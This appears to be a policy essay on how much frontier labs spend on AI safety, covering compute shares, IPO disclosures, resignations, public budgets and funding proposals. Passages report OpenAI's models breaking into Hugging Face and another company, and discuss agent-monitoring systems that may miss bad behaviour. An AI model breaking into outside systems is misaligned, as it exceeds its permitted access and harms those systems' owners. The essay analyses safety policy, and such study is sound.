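Anthropic has published the most useful estimate of how much a developer devotes to safety. Safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents.

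The 6% figure covers only research compute, so it probably leaves out the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. If research used half of Anthropic's total compute, this safety work would have used 3% of the total. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure its whole safety effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers is paid a salary but uses almost no compute.

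Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can already estimate some of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and for running finished models. But readers cannot tell from these estimates how much of the research concerned safety.

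OpenAI's figures measure different things. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the system would add about 2% to the total. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

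Delaying a model's release can cost more than a safety team. If a model would earn $500 million a month, releasing it two weeks late postpones about $230 million in sales, and no safety budget would include that cost.

Promises are even less reliable than disclosures. In 2023, OpenAI said it would give its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that the team received only 1% to 2%.

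| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI, 2023) | Promised share of the compute secured by then | What the team actually received |
| 700,000 GPU hours (OpenAI, June 2026) | Automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | Staff and all other tests |
| 6% (Anthropic, July 2026) | Share of one week's research compute | Staff, and compute that serves customers |
| 20% (OpenAI, August 2026) | Extra compute for the work under new monitoring | All other safety work |
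| Two weeks (OpenAI, August 2026) | Pause in one kind of training | The cost of the delay |

Anyone who set OpenAI's 20% beside Anthropic's 6% would wrongly conclude that OpenAI spends three times as much.

Counts of safety activity are also hard to interpret. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and found that its monitoring system had blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which some 50 reach a human reviewer. The low numbers could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot of bad behaviour.

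### What the share sale revealed

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its filing should be a better source than most, because a company takes a larger legal risk by misleading investors in a securities filing than by exaggerating in a blog post. But American accounting rules require companies to report research spending but not to separate safety research from the rest, so a company can write about safety at length without telling investors how much it spends on it.

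Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This structure lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does not require a set amount of safety spending.

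Anthropic's IPO filing has about 69,800 words on risks. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that this text covers harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He adds that the company's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it says it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to automate the development of better AI. He also thinks Anthropic's filing plays down its willingness to pay for safety, which a company seeking investors has an obvious reason to do.

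Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Lack of cash clearly does not limit its safety team, so an unconditional grant would probably do little for its safety work.

Anthropic also warned investors that its stance on safety could lead to political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers list even remote risks in IPO filings, but this risk was not remote after the Pentagon's sanction. Investors now have a reason to ask whether caution could cost them money.

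### Grading companies from outside

The best-known comparison between companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which Chinese developers received similar grades to Meta and xAI in December 2025. The institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and independent experts graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and everyone else a D or D−. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people.

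The index is useful for finding gaps, but it does not measure spending. Because the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, an expensive but secret research programme would earn no credit. Not every company answered the institute's survey, so some low grades may partly reflect missing responses.

This edition also came out before California's law took effect and before the June export controls. A later edition could show whether grades have risen since, but the institute changes its indicators between editions, so part of any rise could come from those changes.

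### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Several laboratories' safety frameworks allow for weaker safeguards if competitors don't take similar care.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework makes the related point that one company's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

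Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government for regulation. Its February 2026 revision went further by dropping the promise to pause training.

The argument for these clauses is that restraint by one laboratory achieves little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. But the clauses also let the least careful laboratory influence everyone else's standards. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify lowering its own, and a third can cite both. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

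The clauses also give governments a reason to care about safety practices at every laboratory they support. If a subsidy helps a careless developer reach the frontier, its more cautious rivals' own policies may allow them to relax their safeguards.

However, laboratories do not always wait for each other before slowing down. OpenAI paused its training in August even though, according to Constantin, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down.

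### Testimony from people who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 9 September 2026 because he feared AI could cause human extinction. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* describes the surge of public attention that followed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon expected people to be cynical and wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", according to the website The State of AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril.

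In response, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Within days of the resignation, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its August pause supports that reply, although the pause came only after its models had broken into another company.

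These people saw things that outsiders can't, and Robinson's job put him in an unusually good position to compare what OpenAI knew with what it published. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Those who stay have salaries and shares to protect, so their silence also isn't good evidence that nothing is wrong.

Some employees who stayed seem to share the concern. Michael Parekh's *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at both companies doubt their most capable internal models can be released safely. Neither person who resigned seems to have given figures on staff or compute. The resignations are evidence that some insiders consider the safety effort inadequate, which could be true even if spending is rising quickly.

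### Public money in Britain

Governments publish more about their budgets than laboratories do. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The institute tests frontier models and pays for outside research. By 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions, began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, partly through contributions from companies.

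In its July 2025 compute roadmap, the British government promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, including up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. At £66 million a year, the institute would cost £330 million over five years, so Britain would spend about £6 on compute for every £1 on the institute. Counting the whole Alignment Project as safety spending too would reduce that to about £5.60.

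This ratio is at best a rough comparison of priorities. Safety researchers also use public supercomputers, so some of the £2 billion is safety spending. The roadmap's figure is a maximum, and governments can withdraw such promises. In 2023 the government promised £900 million for a very powerful supercomputer and other AI computing, but the next government shelved much of the plan in 2024.

The ratio also leaves out private money. The American laboratories whose models the institute tests buy most of their compute elsewhere, so a good test by a small British team could affect systems that British subsidies did not fund. There is also no reason to think that a ratio of £1 to £1 would be ideal, since testing a product can cost far less than building it.

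Even a stable budget can pay for different work over time, so a researcher who tracks only the budget can miss changes in what it funds. In 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and, Kraus notes, it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The same calculation gives a much more extreme result for the United States. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Commerce Department's AI safety institute, now called CAISI. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for chip factories, 3,900 times as much. Most of that difference exists because chip factories are expensive to build.

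### Why the effect of a policy is hard to find

OpenAI's pause is an example of the problem. The Commerce Department banned foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the White House finished its testing framework on 3 August. Four days later, OpenAI got strong results from an unreleased model, Astra, and could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI announced the pause and the new monitoring later in August.

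Constantin attributes the decision to the break-in and the Astra results, neither of which was a public measure. That is plausible, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its best product over a much smaller flaw, so it may have reacted more strongly than it would have a year earlier. Even OpenAI's managers might not know how much each event mattered.

Competition also changes from month to month. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A new rival could lead a laboratory to cut testing just as a new law encouraged more, and the two effects might cancel out in its budget.

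More capable models also change the cost of safety work. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI takes over safety research at a similar rate, a laboratory could do more of it with fewer people, so a smaller safety staff would not necessarily mean less safety work.

Governments tend to restrict the laboratories with the most dangerous models, and those laboratories have the most reason to invest in safety anyway. A simple comparison of regulated and unregulated laboratories would therefore make regulation appear to increase safety investment even if it had no effect.

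Secrecy limits what even researchers with inside access can publish. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal evidence for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. That concern is legitimate, and detailed safety budgets might reveal research plans in the same way, but the redactions mean other researchers have to take the conclusions partly on trust.

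### What evidence would settle it

To measure a policy's effect on safety investment, a researcher would need monthly figures on safety compute, staff time and release delays, starting well before the policy and using the same definitions for every company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose something close to this for compute. Each company would log the chip-hours, user and purpose of its workloads, then publish totals. They think that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, the error could hide a safety programme as large as Anthropic's.

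The figures would also need a comparison group. Suppose laboratories under a new rule raise the share of compute they use for safety from 6% to 9%, while similar laboratories outside it go from 6% to 8%. The rule's effect is then about one percentage point, not three. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is doubtful when one group contains OpenAI and the other contains start-ups.

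A lottery would provide more convincing evidence. Many compute programmes have more applicants than they can supply with chips. A government could choose recipients as usual, randomly require half of them to run specified safety tests, and have outsiders examine every recipient's models a year later. The results would apply best to small developers, but they would show whether the requirement changes developers' behaviour or only adds paperwork.

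There are too few frontier laboratories for a good experiment. A regulator could still start audits at the laboratories in a random order and ask each for budget documents written before and after its audit. With five or six companies, documents showing why managers hired a team would probably be more informative than any statistical test.

### Proposals to pay for safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous scenario, and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. The best rule Gan tested that also takes chips from capability research does only slightly better. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured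 how much an extra chip improves safety. But the results suggest that a government could get more safety work by changing how laboratories use the chips they already have.

A compute grant could increase a laboratory's safety work if its conditions covered all of the laboratory's compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 10,000 units of research compute, 600 of them for safety, and a government gives it 1,000 more on the condition that 200 of those go to safety. The laboratory can meet the condition by moving 200 units of its existing safety work onto the public chips and using the freed chips for capability research. Its safety work would stay at 600 units and fall from 6% to about 5.5% of the total. Requiring 800 units of safety work across the whole laboratory would prevent this. The CHIPS Act guardrails are similarly broad, covering a company's factories in China as well as the ones it builds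 with American money.

Arbel, a law professor, proposes a tax credit for safety research. He compares it with the US credit for research on rare-disease drugs, which redirected money within companies that were already rich. The comparison fits frontier laboratories because they need cash less than they need a reason to spend it on safety.

A 20% tax credit on all safety research would pay a laboratory $20 million for the $100 million it was already spending. If the laboratory then spent another $10 million, the government would have paid $22 million in total for that increase. A credit on the increase alone would cost $2 million. But spending at a fast-growing laboratory rises every year anyway, so even that credit would soon reward increases the laboratory had already planned. A laboratory with no taxable profit would gain little from either version unless the government paid the credit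 in cash.

The most serious objection to both grants and credits is that companies could relabel other spending as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could reasonably call the work safety or capabilities research. Arbel acknowledges the difficulty and proposes audits. He also argues that laboratories already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the damage to their reputation. This is not very reassuring, because an accountant could relabel spending simply by putting a borderline project in the category with the larger subsidy. Paying only for research that has little commercial value would leave less room for relabelling.

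A risk tax would charge developers for the harm they might cause to others. If a model had a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the tax would be $10 million, and safety work that halved the chance would save the developer $5 million. The tax would reward developers directly for reducing risk, but it depends on estimating the probability of harm, and two competent assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. A government could instead tax training compute, which is easy to measure, but a developer would then pay the same tax with excellent safeguards as with none.

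Governments could also reward firms that exceed the legal minimum. Arbel suggests giving safety leaders priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and a presidential medal, and giving customers who use certified AI a tax credit of perhaps 10%. The credit would also give foreign laboratories a reason to get certified, since they would need the certificate to compete on price in America. Faster clearances would have helped Anthropic, which waited 18 months for one. But the Pentagon's treatment of the company shows that officials can use purchasing power to discourage limits as well as reward them.

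The evidence for prestige is weaker than Arbel suggests. He cites an estimate that an American award for quality management produced benefits 820 times its costs, but the agency that runs the award commissioned that estimate. He also notes that workplaces in a voluntary safety programme have injury rates about half their industry's average. Safer workplaces are more likely to qualify, so this doesn't show that the programme made them safer.

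### Box-ticking and capture

Any reward for meeting a standard also encourages companies to do only what the standard lists. A laboratory can run 10,000 hostile prompts cheaply and learn almost nothing if it has already trained its model on similar ones. This happens on a large scale in China, where developers prepare for the content tests required for approval but face no comparable test of whether their models help with hacking. Evaluators could keep some of their tests secret and change them often, but companies would then know less about what they had to achieve.

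Capture is harder to prevent, because the laboratories know the most about frontier safety and governments need their advice. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill is a recent example, since the company may sincerely want strong rules and still prefer ones that suit it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thinks it would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing.

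Companies can also capture policy by persuading governments not to regulate. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that talk of a race with China serves companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads are that short, a country that gives up safety rules to gain a lead may have little time to benefit from it.

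Conditional funding should work best when an independent body chooses the tests and checks the results, and when companies that don't receive the money can see the criteria. If a government left either job to the largest laboratories, it would be paying them to assess themselves.

### Antitrust and joint safety work

An AI company that delays a release alone may lose customers to one that does not, so companies have a reason to make safety commitments together. American antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

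Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei called for a slowdown. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

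The subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support are not necessarily one. If they can, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

The legal risk depends largely on what the laboratories do together. They can share a method for testing jailbreaks, or warn each other about a newly discovered flaw, and still be free to compete, whereas an agreement to delay models by three months restricts what customers can buy. Fear of a lawsuit could still discourage harmless cooperation, because a company's lawyers may find it easier to cancel a meeting than to supervise it.

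OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more cautious approach in which laboratories individually adopt "common limits" based on measurements of their models. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing comparable data and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Decisions that each company makes independently are much safer legally, but a court could still infer an agreement if the companies had coordinated in private. They are also weaker, since any company can change its mind.

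Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step, because an exemption broad enough to cover a joint slowdown could also protect price-fixing. Regulators could instead list the kinds of shared testing and incident reporting they would not challenge. This would not stop private lawsuits, but it would give cautious lawyers a reason to allow meetings between companies.
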